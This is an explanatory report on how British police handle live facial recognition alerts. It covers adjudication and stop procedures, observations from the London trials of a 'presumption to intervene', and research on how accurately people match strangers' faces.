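# Human checks on facial recognition alerts and the police decisions that follow

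## What happens between an alert and a police stop?

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, the set of images of people the police are looking for at that deployment. British police use it in shopping streets, at railway stations and at large events. When a face resembles one on the watchlist closely enough, the software issues an alert. An officer then decides whether the alert is credible, whether to stop the person and, after a stop, whether to release or arrest them.

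London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used live facial recognition since 2016 and moved from trials to full operation in January 2020. Its current policy took effect on 11 September 2024. Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe the policy in detail in their High Court ruling on a challenge to it, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The Met announced on its website that it was reviewing its live facial recognition documents and expected to publish new ones by March 2026. The site still carried that notice in November 2026, with the existing documents in force during the review, so the 2024 policy still appears to apply.

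In retrospective facial recognition, police make the same kind of comparison after the event, searching a stored image of an unknown person, such as a CCTV still, against a database. Under the Metropolitan Police policy for these searches, the software returns ranked possible matches with their scores, and a trained user decides whether any is good enough to pass to the investigating officer. The user does not have to decide before the person walks away. In a third type, which falls between live and retrospective use, an officer photographs someone with a mobile device and searches the picture on the spot. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the national guidance for forces, treats this as fundamentally different from live use because a human has chosen which image to submit. The Met is running a six-month trial of these mobile searches, with 100 officers taking part according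 to Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group that opposes the practice.

### From the camera to the alert

Facial recognition software works only on people inside the "zone of recognition", the part of the camera's field of view where it can capture reliable images of faces. When a passer-by enters this zone, the software detects their face, measures its features and expresses them as a set of numbers, called a biometric template. It then compares that template with the template of every image on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.

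Holgate and Farbey cite a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission who examined 130 Met deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. The average watchlist had 15,537 entries, and the software analysed the faces of about 1.7 million people, roughly 13,000 per deployment.

The software signals an alert when a score exceeds a threshold the force has chosen in advance, so no officer makes a decision at this stage. The Met used a threshold of 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024, tried 0.62 briefly that July and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. These numbers measure likeness on the software's own scale; a score of 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance that the two images show the same person. A higher threshold makes false alerts rarer, but it also makes the software more likely to miss someone on the watchlist who walks past.

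If no score passes the threshold, the software deletes the passer-by's template at once and blurs their face in the footage that police staff see. The blurring protects privacy, but as a side effect it prevents anyone watching the screen from spotting a wanted person the software has missed, so people exercise judgement only after an alert.

### Adjudication

The officer who reviews an alert sees the picture the camera has just taken and the one from the watchlist. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), which covers a pilot on the railways, says the system also gives some context on why the police may be interested in the person.

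Comparing the pictures to decide whether the alert is credible is called adjudication. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy*, written for immigration enforcement, defines it as a human assessment by an "engagement officer", with help from the system's operator where needed, and presents its terms as the ones police forces share. In the Metropolitan Police's arrangement, the operator watches the footage in real time, makes sure the system is working properly and supports the Engagement Officers. These specially trained police officers assess whether the match is "viable" and, if it is, decide whether to act on it. A Met leaflet for the public says that an officer at the scene decides whether to speak to the person.

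Under the Met policy, Engagement Officers must consider whether something other than the person's identity could have caused the alert. The policy groups these causes as subject, system and environmental factors. Examples include an old watchlist photograph of someone whose face has since changed and a crowded zone of recognition. An alert must not automatically lead to a stop, but once the adjudication and a risk assessment support approaching the person, the "general expectation" is that officers will do so. The risk assessment also affects how they approach, for instance if they think the person may be carrying a weapon.

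In a letter published by UK Parliament, the government said that an officer first judges whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to engage with the person, and only then what action to take. An officer can therefore accept the match and still decide against a stop, or make the stop and take no further action.

The British Transport Police and Home Office instructions on responding to alerts set no time limit, but in practice the time available depends on how quickly the passer-by moves away. Someone walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres a second is more than 40 metres away after half a minute, and in a busy street may well be out of sight. In that time, police have to compare the two pictures, send any message to colleagues and walk over to the person. Staffing also affects the time available, and British Transport Police warn that too large a watchlist can take more people to manage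 the alerts than a deployment has.

These are written rules, and researchers who watched the London trials of 2018 to 2019 saw how officers worked under earlier ones.

### Where the adjudicator sits

Forces differ in how far they separate the person who judges the match from the person who makes the stop. According to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's news report *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*, the Met's cameras used to sit on vans and worked only when officers were in the vehicle. In October 2025 the force began a pilot in Croydon with cameras on lamp posts and other street furniture. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* explains that the system works in the same way as on the vans, except that staff monitor the feeds remotely. The force switches the cameras on only when officers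 are on the ground. Remote monitoring takes the operator off the street, but the policy still leaves the decision to stop someone with the Engagement Officers. The arrangement is set to spread. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, the force promised static cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

On the railways, either the operator or an engagement officer may review the alert, and the reviewer records the decision in the software. The engagement officer has the final say on whether to respond.

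The process has the most steps at ports, where the Home Office uses live facial recognition to find people such as those under deportation orders. Under the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), a police officer operates the equipment and reviews each alert. If that officer thinks the faces match, an immigration officer reviews the alert too. If both agree, the immigration officer sends a description of the passenger to a colleague, who approaches the passenger, establishes their identity, nationality and immigration status, and decides what to do next.

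Two people therefore have to accept the match before anyone is stopped, which gives two chances to catch a false alert. But the second step takes time, and some information is lost. The procedure mentions a description but no picture, so the officer who meets the passenger may never have compared the two images. A description of clothing and build could also fit more than one person coming off the same ferry. This arrangement is slightly at odds with a general rule in the same document that an engagement officer must always be satisfied there is a match before approaching anyone, because an officer working from a description has to take the match largely on trust.

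### The stop and the identity check

Police documents call the stop an "engagement". The officer speaks to the person and tries to establish who they are by asking questions, looking at documents, searching police records or taking fingerprints. This check draws on evidence that the adjudicator, who had only two pictures of faces, did not have.

The stop of Shaun Thompson, one of the claimants in the High Court case, shows what the check involves. Thompson, a volunteer community worker, walked past a Met deployment near London Bridge on 23 February 2024, before the present policy took effect. He looked like his brother, who was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for his arrest, and the resemblance triggered an alert. Holgate and Farbey recount that the officers who stopped Thompson doubted he was the man on the list but still questioned him and made him prove his identity.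 They threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. The stop ended after the officers considered the Police National Computer's information about his brother and Thompson showed them a photograph of his passport on his phone.

The identity check worked in that the officers did not arrest the wrong man, but Thompson had to show that he was not the person they were looking for.

If the check shows that the person is not the one on the watchlist, the officers should let them go. If it confirms the match, the officers may or may not arrest them. Some people are on watchlists because a court has imposed conditions on them, and the officer may only want to know whether they are complying. Under the Met policy, officers should not arrest, search or detain someone on the basis of an alert alone. They should first make enough further enquiries to satisfy themselves that they have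 grounds. The policy lets an officer make the arrest first if the person does not cooperate and the officer honestly believes that the arrest cannot wait. The officer must then complete the checks as soon as practicable, so that the decision to arrest is reviewed promptly.

Afterwards, the engagement officer reports the outcome to the operator. Under the Home Office procedure, the operator should log how they assessed each alert, whether officers decided to approach the person, and what happened as a result.

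### Two ways to go wrong

At adjudication, the officer can make two mistakes. They can accept a false alert, meaning an alert on someone who is not the watchlisted person, which leads to a wrongful stop, or they can reject a correct alert and let the watchlisted person walk on.

| | Officer accepts the alert and makes a stop | Officer rejects the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Passer-by is the watchlisted person** | Police find the person they were looking for | The person walks on |
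| **Passer-by is someone else** | Wrongful stop | The passer-by walks on, probably unaware of the alert |

Adjudication and the identity check are both human checks on the same alert, but they protect people from different things. Adjudication comes before the stop, so only it can spare a passer-by from being stopped. The identity check can keep a wrongful stop from leading to a wrongful arrest, but by then an officer has stopped someone in public and asked them to account for themselves. A force that relied on the identity check alone would stop everyone the software flagged and then check who they were.

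The identity check usually reveals a wrong acceptance during the stop, but it cannot reveal a wrong rejection. When an officer rejects an alert, nobody asks the passer-by for a name, so the officer does not find out whether the rejection was right. The only record is a log entry, which looks the same whether the rejection was right or wrong. Adjudicators receive no alert at all for people the software misses.

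An officer who demands a closer likeness before accepting an alert will make fewer wrongful stops but let more wanted people pass, and an officer who defers more readily to the software will do the reverse. Requiring a second reviewer to agree, as at the ports, has the same effect as making the officer stricter. Both mistakes will become less common only if reviewers get better at telling strangers' faces apart or have better images to work with.

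How much each mistake matters depends on who is on the watchlist. The Met's lists can include people suspected of serious crimes, people wanted by the courts and, at some deployments, missing persons. Letting a violent suspect walk past may do far more harm than missing someone whose bail conditions an officer wanted to check. When officers stop the wrong person, the reason for the watchlist entry makes less difference to that person, except that officers are likely to approach more forcefully if they believe they are facing a dangerous suspect.

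## What did researchers see when they watched officers respond to alerts?

The most detailed independent account of officers handling live alerts comes from London, where the Metropolitan Police ran ten trial deployments between August 2016 and February 2019, using real watchlists and making real arrests. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers the last six from beginning to end: two at the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford, two in Soho and two in Romford town centre. Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, observed the deployments, and Daragh Murray, a law lecturer there, led the legal analysis.

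Fussey spent most of the time in the control room, where officers monitored the camera feeds and discussed the alerts. This was a fixed room at Stratford and a van everywhere else. He also sat in on briefings and debriefings and talked to officers on the street. His access was unusually good: the Met agreed to every request to speak to someone, and its technical evaluators compared their counts with the researchers' so that both worked from the same figures. The Economic and Social Research Council, a public research funder, funded the work, not the police. However, the officers knew that a researcher was watching, and from the control room he could see only part of what happened on the street.

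The trials also used settings that the Met has since changed. The software gave an alert at a similarity score of 0.55, and the watchlists held between 306 and 2,401 entries, compared with an average of more than 15,000 in recent deployments.

### What happened to 42 alerts

The software issued 46 alerts during the six deployments. Fussey and Murray excluded three that came before the street teams were in place and one repeat alert on someone officers had already stopped that day, which left 42. Officers rejected 16 of these and tried to stop the person in the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22. Identity checks showed that the software had matched 14 of the 22 incorrectly and eight correctly.

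| Deployment | Alerts counted | Rejected | Person lost in the crowd | Wrongful stops | Correct stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
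| **Total** | **42** | **16** | **4** | **14** | **8** |

At Stratford, officers accepted every alert, and all five people they stopped had been misidentified. They also accepted the first two alerts in Soho. Officers first rejected an alert at 13:28 on 17 December 2018, midway through the third deployment, when the software matched a passer-by to a picture of a much older woman. By then they had accepted seven alerts in a row and had been wrong about six. Police arrested one of those six people anyway, because a fingerprint check showed that the person was wanted for something unrelated to the watchlist.

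Officers rejected alerts more often from that point. The next day in Soho, they rejected six of nine alerts, two because the software had matched people of different sexes. Fussey and Murray saw the adjudicators grow more confident in their own judgement as the trials went on. Other things also changed, including the size of the watchlists and the quality of the cameras, so experience may not fully explain the increase in rejections.

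Adjudicators were supposed to decide "on the balance of probability", accepting a match only if it was more likely right than wrong. If they had done so, more than half of the stops should have been correct, but only eight of 22 were. Fussey and Murray conclude that officers' judgement of the alerts was "extremely unreliable". Their evidence comes almost entirely from the alerts that officers accepted, because nobody checked the identity of the people in the 16 alerts that officers rejected.

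### Who decided, and when

The control room was supposed to decide whom to stop, then radio their description to an "intervention team" on the street. In practice, things often didn't happen in that order.

Usually more than one officer sat at the screens. This added scrutiny, but colleagues could reach different answers about the same face, and at different speeds. At 13:00 on the second day in Soho, the system produced an alert with a score of 0.63, but officers could not enlarge the picture. One officer left the van at once to catch the person. The others kept comparing the images and were beginning to think the difference in age ruled out a match. By then their colleague had made the stop, and the identity check confirmed the match.

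Only one of the day's nine alerts led to a confirmed match. Fussey and Murray warn against treating that match as a vindication, because officers rejected six of the other alerts and lost track of the person in the remaining two. If officers had rushed to stop someone after every alert, most of the stops would probably have been wrongful.

By the last deployment, the rule was that officers would intervene if those in the van disagreed about an alert, so one officer who believed it was enough to prompt an attempted stop. At 15:27 on 14 February 2019, the officers in the van disagreed about a woman and radioed the street team to stop her. The team lost her in the crowd, and the officers in the van then decided that she was not the person on the watchlist.

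Officers in the van also sent descriptions to the street team while they were still deciding whether to accept a match. This made sense because it gave them time to think and made it easier for the team to keep the person in sight. But every time they did it, the team tried to stop the person, even when the officers in the van ended up rejecting the match. At the first Romford deployment, on the coldest day of the winter, they sent colleagues to look for someone in a black coat with a fur hood. The team could not find the person, and the officers in the van later concluded that the match had probably been wrong. Fussey and Murray recommend distinguishing more clearly between telling a team to keep someone in view and telling it to stop them.

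Handheld devices moved some decisions from the van to officers on the street. The tablets that street officers carried at Stratford and Soho mostly failed or went unused. At Romford they had smaller devices that worked and received each alert at the same time as the van. The Met intended these devices to give officers a picture of the person they were looking for and let them check the van's decision against the person's face. But the devices had no threshold, so their ranked lists of possible matches included scores below 0.55, and street officers had more doubtful suggestions to sift through than the adjudicators did.

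On the last day at Romford, street officers with devices made the final decision to stop someone at least five times. Three of the five people were not on the watchlist. Street officers often overruled the team in the van when it decided to leave someone alone, but never when it decided on a stop. The second check could therefore add stops but in practice never prevented one. In the Home Office's two-person review at ports, by contrast, a second opinion can only reduce the number of stops.

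One of the three people wrongly stopped was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. The alert came at 16:31 with a score of 0.56, barely above the threshold, and the street team acted on it before the adjudicators in the van had finished reviewing it. Five plain-clothes officers surrounded the boy about 20 metres from the van and led him by the wrists into a side street. One of the researchers saw this at close quarters and later reviewed video footage of it. The boy was visibly distressed. The identity check showed that he was not the person on the watchlist, and the adjudicators also rejected the alert. A woman then began shouting at the officers about how they were treating a child.

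Senior officers acknowledged afterwards that the force had to change how its teams approached people. More than one said police culture made it hard for senior ranks to tell uniformed officers how to act on the street.

Across all six deployments, between five and seven of the 26 attempted stops went ahead even though officers in the van had rejected the match, were about to, or did so soon afterwards. The exact number depends on two stops at Romford. Fussey and Murray write that officers in the van had discarded both matches, but their log of alerts does not support this, and in it they attribute one of the stops to those officers still being busy with the previous alert. If both stops are included, officers caught up with five of the seven people, and two of those five were on the watchlist, about the same proportion as for all 22 completed stops.

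These numbers are far too small to settle anything, but they don't suggest that the van's slower verdicts were better than the street officers' quick ones. They also include evidence of a mistake that normally leaves no trace, which is letting someone on the watchlist go. Police confirmed eight people as being on the watchlist during the trials, and two of them would probably have walked on if all the street officers had waited for the van.

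### The presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray call the overall pattern a "presumption to intervene". After an alert, officers were inclined to stop the person, and doubt often did not deter them. Much of the evidence concerns the conditions they worked in.

One influence on officers was the briefings, whose leaders told them, correctly, that an alert did not establish anyone's identity and that further checks had to follow. The leaders also praised the software. Before the first Stratford deployment one officer called it "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system", and the following month another called it "very accurate, despite misinformation". Even if the first claim had been true, it would have meant only that the software missed nobody on the watchlist, whereas an adjudicator needs to know how often it picks out the wrong person. Fussey and Murray heard less of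 this overconfidence towards the end of the trials, and the people who operated the system were more cautious.

The street team's position determined how long adjudicators had to assess an alert. At Stratford the officers stood directly beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them, so the person was walking past them within seconds of an alert. The control room had to decide almost at once or lose the advantage of having officers so close. Moving the team further away gives adjudicators longer but makes it more likely that the person disappears. Fussey and Murray would accept that risk because most of the matches that officers checked turned out to be wrong.

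Equipment failures used up more of the time. At 14:22 on the first day in Soho, an adjudicating officer tried to radio a description and found that neither the radio nor the tablets worked. He leaned out of the van, tried the radio again, and then set off on foot after the passer-by, who had by then crossed almost all of Leicester Square. He had decided to go almost instantly, and the decision was wrong. A calmer look showed that the face in the watchlist picture had moles that the passer-by did not have, and eyes of a different colour. *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, a 2021 article by Fussey, Davies and Innes, reproduces the field note.

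Boredom may also have affected how officers responded. The second Stratford deployment lasted ten hours and produced a single alert, late in the afternoon, which matched a woman to an entry for serious firearms offences. Fussey and colleagues describe a flurry of activity. The woman had already merged into the crowd in the shopping centre. She was eventually found on the centre's security cameras, and she was not the person on the watchlist. The researchers suspect that after hours of inactivity officers are more willing to go along with a rare alert because it gives them something to do. This is plausible but untested, and Fussey and Murray only propose measuring it.

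The procedures are fairly strong evidence of a general presumption to intervene. A rule to intervene when opinion is split is a presumption by definition, and so is a second check that never prevents a stop. The fact that officers accepted 26 of 42 alerts is weaker evidence. An unbiased adjudicator might accept that many if the pictures really did look alike, and after the first rejection, officers turned down nearly half of the alerts they received.

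### Suspicion and discretion in London and South Wales

South Wales Police was running trials at about the same time. Bethan Davies and Martin Innes of Cardiff University evaluated the force's use of live facial recognition in 2017 and 2018, in a study the force funded, and watched seven deployments for a total of 35 hours. Fussey observed for more than 50 hours in London. The two teams worked independently and compared results only after they had collected most of their data. The 2021 article combines their findings.

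The presumption to intervene seems to have been partly a local habit, since officers in London settled every disagreement in favour of a stop and officers in South Wales did not. Operators in South Wales also accepted a smaller share of alerts. Their first deployment, at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, is a special case because poor watchlist pictures helped to produce 2,632 alerts, of which operators accepted 78. At later events they accepted 80 of 268, or about 30 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in London. This does not prove they were more careful, because they may have had more alerts that were obviously wrong. The share also ranged from none of five alerts at one concert to all six at another.

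Fussey and colleagues interpret the combined material using the sociologist David Matza's distinction between two kinds of suspicion. Under "incidental" suspicion, police start from a crime and look for evidence linking a particular person to it, while under "bureaucratic" suspicion they start from people already in their records. A watchlist made from custody photographs is a very direct form of bureaucratic suspicion, and the software then points officers to possible matches in a crowd. An officer who receives an alert is interpreting a suggestion from the software rather than making the identification himself, as he would if he recognized a wanted man in the street. On this account, the alert primes the officer to see a suspect before he begins the comparison.

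Other information on the screen may add to the effect. South Wales Police colour-coded their watchlists, with red for people who might be dangerous. Operators were noticeably concerned when they could not find someone marked red. Some officers also considered the type of offence when deciding whether two faces matched, although this has no bearing on appearance.

Similarity scores also swayed officers. Trainers in South Wales told operators to ignore the scores and look at the pictures, but operators regularly read high scores aloud, and in several London cases a high score tipped the decision towards a stop. Officers had some reason to use the scores. In Fussey and Murray's log for Soho and Romford, six of the eight people correctly identified had scored above 0.60, while nobody whom officers wrongly stopped had. But an adjudicator who relies on the score is partly repeating the software's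 judgment instead of providing the second opinion the role requires.

Officers also shape the system by choosing who goes on the watchlist, where the cameras stand and how high to set the threshold for an alert, which South Wales Police raised from 0.55 to 0.59 during their trial. The Met justified its Soho deployments by pointing to disorder at night, but ran them in the daytime because the cameras performed badly in low light. In South Wales, an officer used to ordinary CCTV zoomed out to see more of the street, and the added load on the computer stopped the software from detecting any faces.

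Officers also differed in how much they trusted the alerts. One South Wales operator became frustrated when his van produced no correct alerts while colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests that day, and he began to doubt whatever the system suggested. The researchers therefore prefer the term "assisted" to "automated" facial recognition. They add that the Court of Appeal, in its 2020 ruling against South Wales Police, criticized officers' discretion over watchlists and locations but overlooked their discretion over whether to believe an alert.

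The evidence for this second half is solid, because the researchers saw different people treat similar alerts differently. Priming is harder to establish by watching. An observer in a van can hear an officer read out a score and then accept the match, but cannot know how the same officer would have judged the same two pictures without the alert.

### The Met's response

Fussey and Murray sent the Met a draft of their report so that it could correct errors and reply, but the force chose not to reply. After the findings were public, Duncan Ball, a deputy assistant commissioner, said he was "extremely disappointed with the negative and unbalanced tone" of the report. The policing journalist Thompson (2019) quoted him that July in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. Ball said the deployments had succeeded in identifying wanted offenders and that the public would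 expect the force to try new methods.

The argument in the press was mainly about error rates. The headline figure of four in five counts every alert that police did not confirm as an error, including 20 that nobody checked, while the Met divided its errors by all the faces scanned and got 0.1 per cent. In the remarks that Thompson quotes, Ball does not dispute Fussey and Murray's observations that, after an alert, officers left the van early, settled disagreements by stopping the person, or acted on a handheld device before the adjudicators had finished.

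### What anyone has observed since

No independent study published since then appears to have had a researcher observe officers as they assess live alerts, although use of the technology has grown considerably. British police scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026).

Much of the later academic work returns to the same fieldwork. Fussey and Murray (2023), in *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, summarize the London trials again. Fussey (2025), in the handbook chapter *Facial recognition*, relies on the 2021 article for the claim that the technology primes officers, and warns that the capabilities of human adjudication are "easily overstated". The most substantial addition is Fussey and Murray's 2025 book, *Facial Recognition Surveillance*. Its publisher advertises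 "rare ethnographic access" to police deployments, and an endorsement connects that access with the Met's trials, so the book seems to analyze the trial period more fully rather than examine present practice. Gikay (2026), responding to a Home Office consultation, lists Fussey and Murray among those who propose a moratorium on the technology.

Other researchers have asked officers about live facial recognition without watching them use it. *Policing faces* (Urquhart and Miranda, 2021) drew on the views of 26 frontline officers and found concern and scepticism. But sceptical officers may still go along with an alert when they have only seconds to decide.

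Official inspection has not filled the gap either. The police inspectorate for England and Wales reported in November 2026 on how investigators handle facial recognition results, but it covered only retrospective searches, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

Journalists and campaigners watch live deployments from the pavement. Wilding went to one outside Hammersmith station in March 2026 and found about ten uniformed officers standing around a van, but he describes no alert or stop. Big Brother Watch and Liberty, another civil liberties group, had observers on the street at almost all of the 2016 to 2019 trials, and Big Brother Watch's director, Silkie Carlo, has continued to monitor the technology. These observers can record how officers treat the people they stop, and Carlo spoke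 to the schoolboy's mother after the Romford stop. But they can't see the pictures the adjudicator compared, and they don't learn of alerts that officers reject without leaving the van. They also tend to oppose the technology and to publicize the stops that go wrong.

The 2024 stop of Shaun Thompson, the best-documented recent one, became public because he complained and went to court. Holgate and Farbey recount that the officers decided to question him despite their doubts. That looks much like a presumption to intervene, but one contested stop cannot show how often officers behave this way.

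It is hard to say how far the 2019 findings still hold. The Met now uses a higher threshold, which should remove many of the doubtful alerts that officers dealt with at Soho and Romford. Its policy also gives the decision to trained officers at the scene, making official the street teams' habit of deciding for themselves. The policy requires officers to finish the comparison before the stop, whereas at Romford they sometimes set off before anyone had finished comparing, and no independent observer has checked whether they now wait.

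In written evidence to a House of Lords committee in 2021, Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens called for monitoring of how often, and in what circumstances, people decide against a tool's advice (quoted in Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*). This would be less demanding than another field study, and forces could do much of it from their own records. A log like the one in the Home Office procedure would show how often adjudicators reject alerts, though it probably wouldn't record when an officer leaves the van while colleagues are still looking at the screen.

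## How well can ordinary reviewers tell whether two images show the same stranger?

Haste, broken radios and a readiness to intervene contributed to the wrongful stops in the London trials, but comparing the two pictures is difficult in itself. Psychologists use the term "unfamiliar face matching" for judging whether two images show the same person when the viewer does not know the people shown. Most of their experiments concern identity documents, not street cameras. According to the 2024 paper *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person gets 10 to 30 per cent of these judgements wrong, depending on the test. Individual results range from almost no mistakes to barely better than guessing.

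### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

Someone who knows a face well has learned how much it can vary by seeing it from many angles, in different lights and perhaps over many years. A reviewer comparing two pictures of a stranger has no such experience. Papesh (2018) explains in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice* that small changes in pose, lighting or camera angle can make two photographs of one person look like two people, even when both were taken on the same day. A different camera has a similar effect, and so does the passage of time, which matters because a watchlist photograph can be years old. In a 2013 experiment described in *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition*, people recognized 90 per cent of true matches when the photographs came from the same day, but only 70 per cent when they were taken several months apart.

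When people match strangers' faces, they seem to compare the pictures more than the people in them. Turning a face upside down disrupts the way people normally recognize it. Yet in experiments reviewed in *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* (2025), people who were good at matching strangers' faces upright were also good at matching them upside down. Their skill with strangers' faces had little to do with how well they handled familiar ones.

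People may overrate their ability to match strangers' faces because they recognize friends without effort and expect to do as well with strangers. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, note that volunteers are often surprised by how hard the task is. They suggest that even passport officers may not realize how hard it is, because officers rarely find out whether their decisions were right. The experiment did not test this guess about the officers.

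### Shop staff and passport officers

In an early test outside the laboratory, Kemp, Towell and Pike had six regular cashiers at a London supermarket check photo credit cards. They published the study in 1997, after The Independent's *Photo-cards lose credit* (1995) had reported the results from a conference. The 44 students who posed as shoppers had four cards each. One card showed the student as they looked that day, and another showed them with cosmetic changes. The other two were fraudulent, one showing a lookalike and the other somebody quite different.

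The cashiers accepted 64 per cent of the lookalike cards and about a third of the cards whose photographs looked nothing like the shopper. They also rejected 14 per cent of the valid ones. Bobak, Dowsett and Bate (2016), in *Solving the Border Control Problem*, find the result striking because the cashiers knew about the experiment and were presumably on their guard. But there were only six cashiers, and some of their errors may have come from accepting cards they doubted to avoid accusing a customer, rather than from failing to see the difference.

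White and Kemp's team tested people whose job is to check identities. At the Sydney passport office, 34 students walked from desk to desk presenting numbered cards to 30 passport officers. Each officer typed in the number, saw a photograph on a laptop for ten seconds and decided whether it showed the student. The students did not know whether the photograph was theirs, so they could not reveal a mismatch by looking nervous.

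The officers rejected 6 per cent of the valid photographs and accepted 14 per cent of the false ones. The test conditions favoured the officers because the valid photographs were only a few days old and the researchers had to choose each lookalike from 17 students of the same sex. A real impostor can look for a passport whose owner resembles them.

Two years later the researchers ran a second test with pairs of photographs, comparing 27 officers with 38 students. Each pair contained a new picture and one from either the earlier experiment or a current identity document. Both groups did poorly, together missing 29 per cent of the true matches and accepting 11 per cent of the false ones. The officers took much longer to decide but had a small advantage only when matching new pictures to official ID. On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard set of 40 pairs, officers scored 79 per cent and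 the general population 81 per cent.

The table puts these results beside a 2026 experiment with pairs chosen by software.

| Experiment | Who compared what | True matches rejected | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp, Towell and Pike | Six cashiers; shopper and card photograph | 14% | 64% for lookalikes, about 35% for others |
| White and colleagues, 2014 | 30 passport officers; live person and recent photograph | 6% | 14% |
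| White and colleagues, 2014 | 27 passport officers and 38 students; two photographs taken years apart | 29% | 11% |
| Edakoth and colleagues, 2026 | 801 untrained volunteers; two good photographs picked by software | 33%, counting "not sure" | 9% to 21% |

A single accuracy figure can mislead because the balance between missing true matches and accepting false ones varies between experiments and between people. According to *Understanding face matching* (2022), people who are good at recognizing true matches are not usually better than others at spotting false ones. Only skill at spotting false matches helps a passer-by who is not on the watchlist.

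### What changes when software picks the faces

In the passport office, the experimenters could choose lookalikes only from a small group of students, whereas facial recognition software searches a far larger group and returns the most similar faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how accurately people judge those faces. They ran Australian passport photographs through commercial software, which searched a database of more than a million photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the person they had searched for. Participants had to pick out that person or say that the person was absent.

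Thirty-six students answered correctly on 45 per cent of the lists for adults, 41 per cent for adolescents and 39 per cent for children. Half of the lists did not contain the person, so a student who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent but missed every match.

In a second experiment, 24 passport officers who used this software at work scored 48 per cent, the same as a group of untrained students and members of the public. The officers had been in the job for eight years on average. Seven specialist facial examiners scored 69 per cent.

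Age differences between the photographs explain some of the errors, but only on lists that contained the person. Participants did about as badly on lists that did not. White and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the size of the database. In a 1999 experiment, people had a 30 per cent error rate on lists of ten faces that humans had selected from a much smaller collection. A search of a million faces is likely to turn up closer lookalikes. The comparison is loose, since the photographs in the 1999 experiment were also taken minutes apart, but the explanation fits the results.

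The experiment closest to a live alert is in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed people single pairs of photographs that four commercial programs had wrongly matched. To find them, they had each program score a little over two million possible pairs, drawn from photographs of about 2,000 people, and took high-scoring pairs of different people from three score bands.

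The bands correspond to how strictly an operator sets the threshold. The false match rate (the share of pairs of different people that score above the threshold) was between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 in the lowest band, and between one in 100,000 and one in a million in the highest. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged nine pairs of different people and three pairs of the same person, with no time limit and without knowing the software's decision.

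Reviewers accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches in the lowest band and 21 per cent in the highest. Raising the threshold removes the false matches that are easiest to spot, so those that still reach the reviewer are harder to catch. A high threshold does not necessarily lead to more wrongful stops, because moving from a false match rate of one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 makes false matches a hundred times rarer, while the reviewers' error rate rises about two and a half times.

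Volunteers also accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some programs as from others, although all four programs were about equally accurate on their own. A police force that buys software based on its benchmark scores would not see this difference.

The experiment used only 39 different pairs of faces. Volunteers may also have got into the habit of answering "different", because three quarters of the pairs each of them saw showed different people. The researchers chose the hardest false matches in each band and the lowest-scoring true matches, which would make both kinds of error more common than in an average sample.

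However, a police deployment can produce closer lookalikes because it compares more pairs of faces. An average Met deployment checks about 13,000 passers-by against 15,500 watchlist entries, which makes some 200 million pairs, roughly 90 times as many as the researchers had to choose from.

### Practice, training and feedback

Job experience does not seem to help. Officers who had served longer did not perform better in either of the Australian studies. Papesh ran a larger test, showing 30 pairs of photographs to 848 American notaries, who check identities before witnessing signatures, and to 67 bank employees and 35 students. The three groups performed alike. Among professionals aged 30 to 50, those who checked more than ten documents a week did no better than those who checked none. Older participants did somewhat worse.

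A likely reason is that people who check documents seldom learn of their mistakes. Adjudicators, by contrast, usually find out within minutes whether the alerts they accept were correct, but not whether the ones they reject were. This feedback could make officers more sceptical, as seems to have happened during the London trials, without teaching them to recognize true matches. Even in experiments that give feedback on every kind of decision, the gains are modest. Bobak and colleagues also mention small improvements when two people decide together.

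Evidence on short training courses is mixed. Nearly all the Sydney officers had completed a module that told them to "break the face into parts and compare each segment", but they did no better than students. The title of a 2018 paper, *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, reports a benefit, and Edakoth and colleagues cite other research in which inexperienced reviewers improved after learning to focus on particular features. The choice of features may matter. In the Soho case where an officer ran after the wrong man, moles and eye colour would have revealed the mistake. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) reports that many agencies require no training and that it is still unclear whether training can meaningfully improve people's ability.

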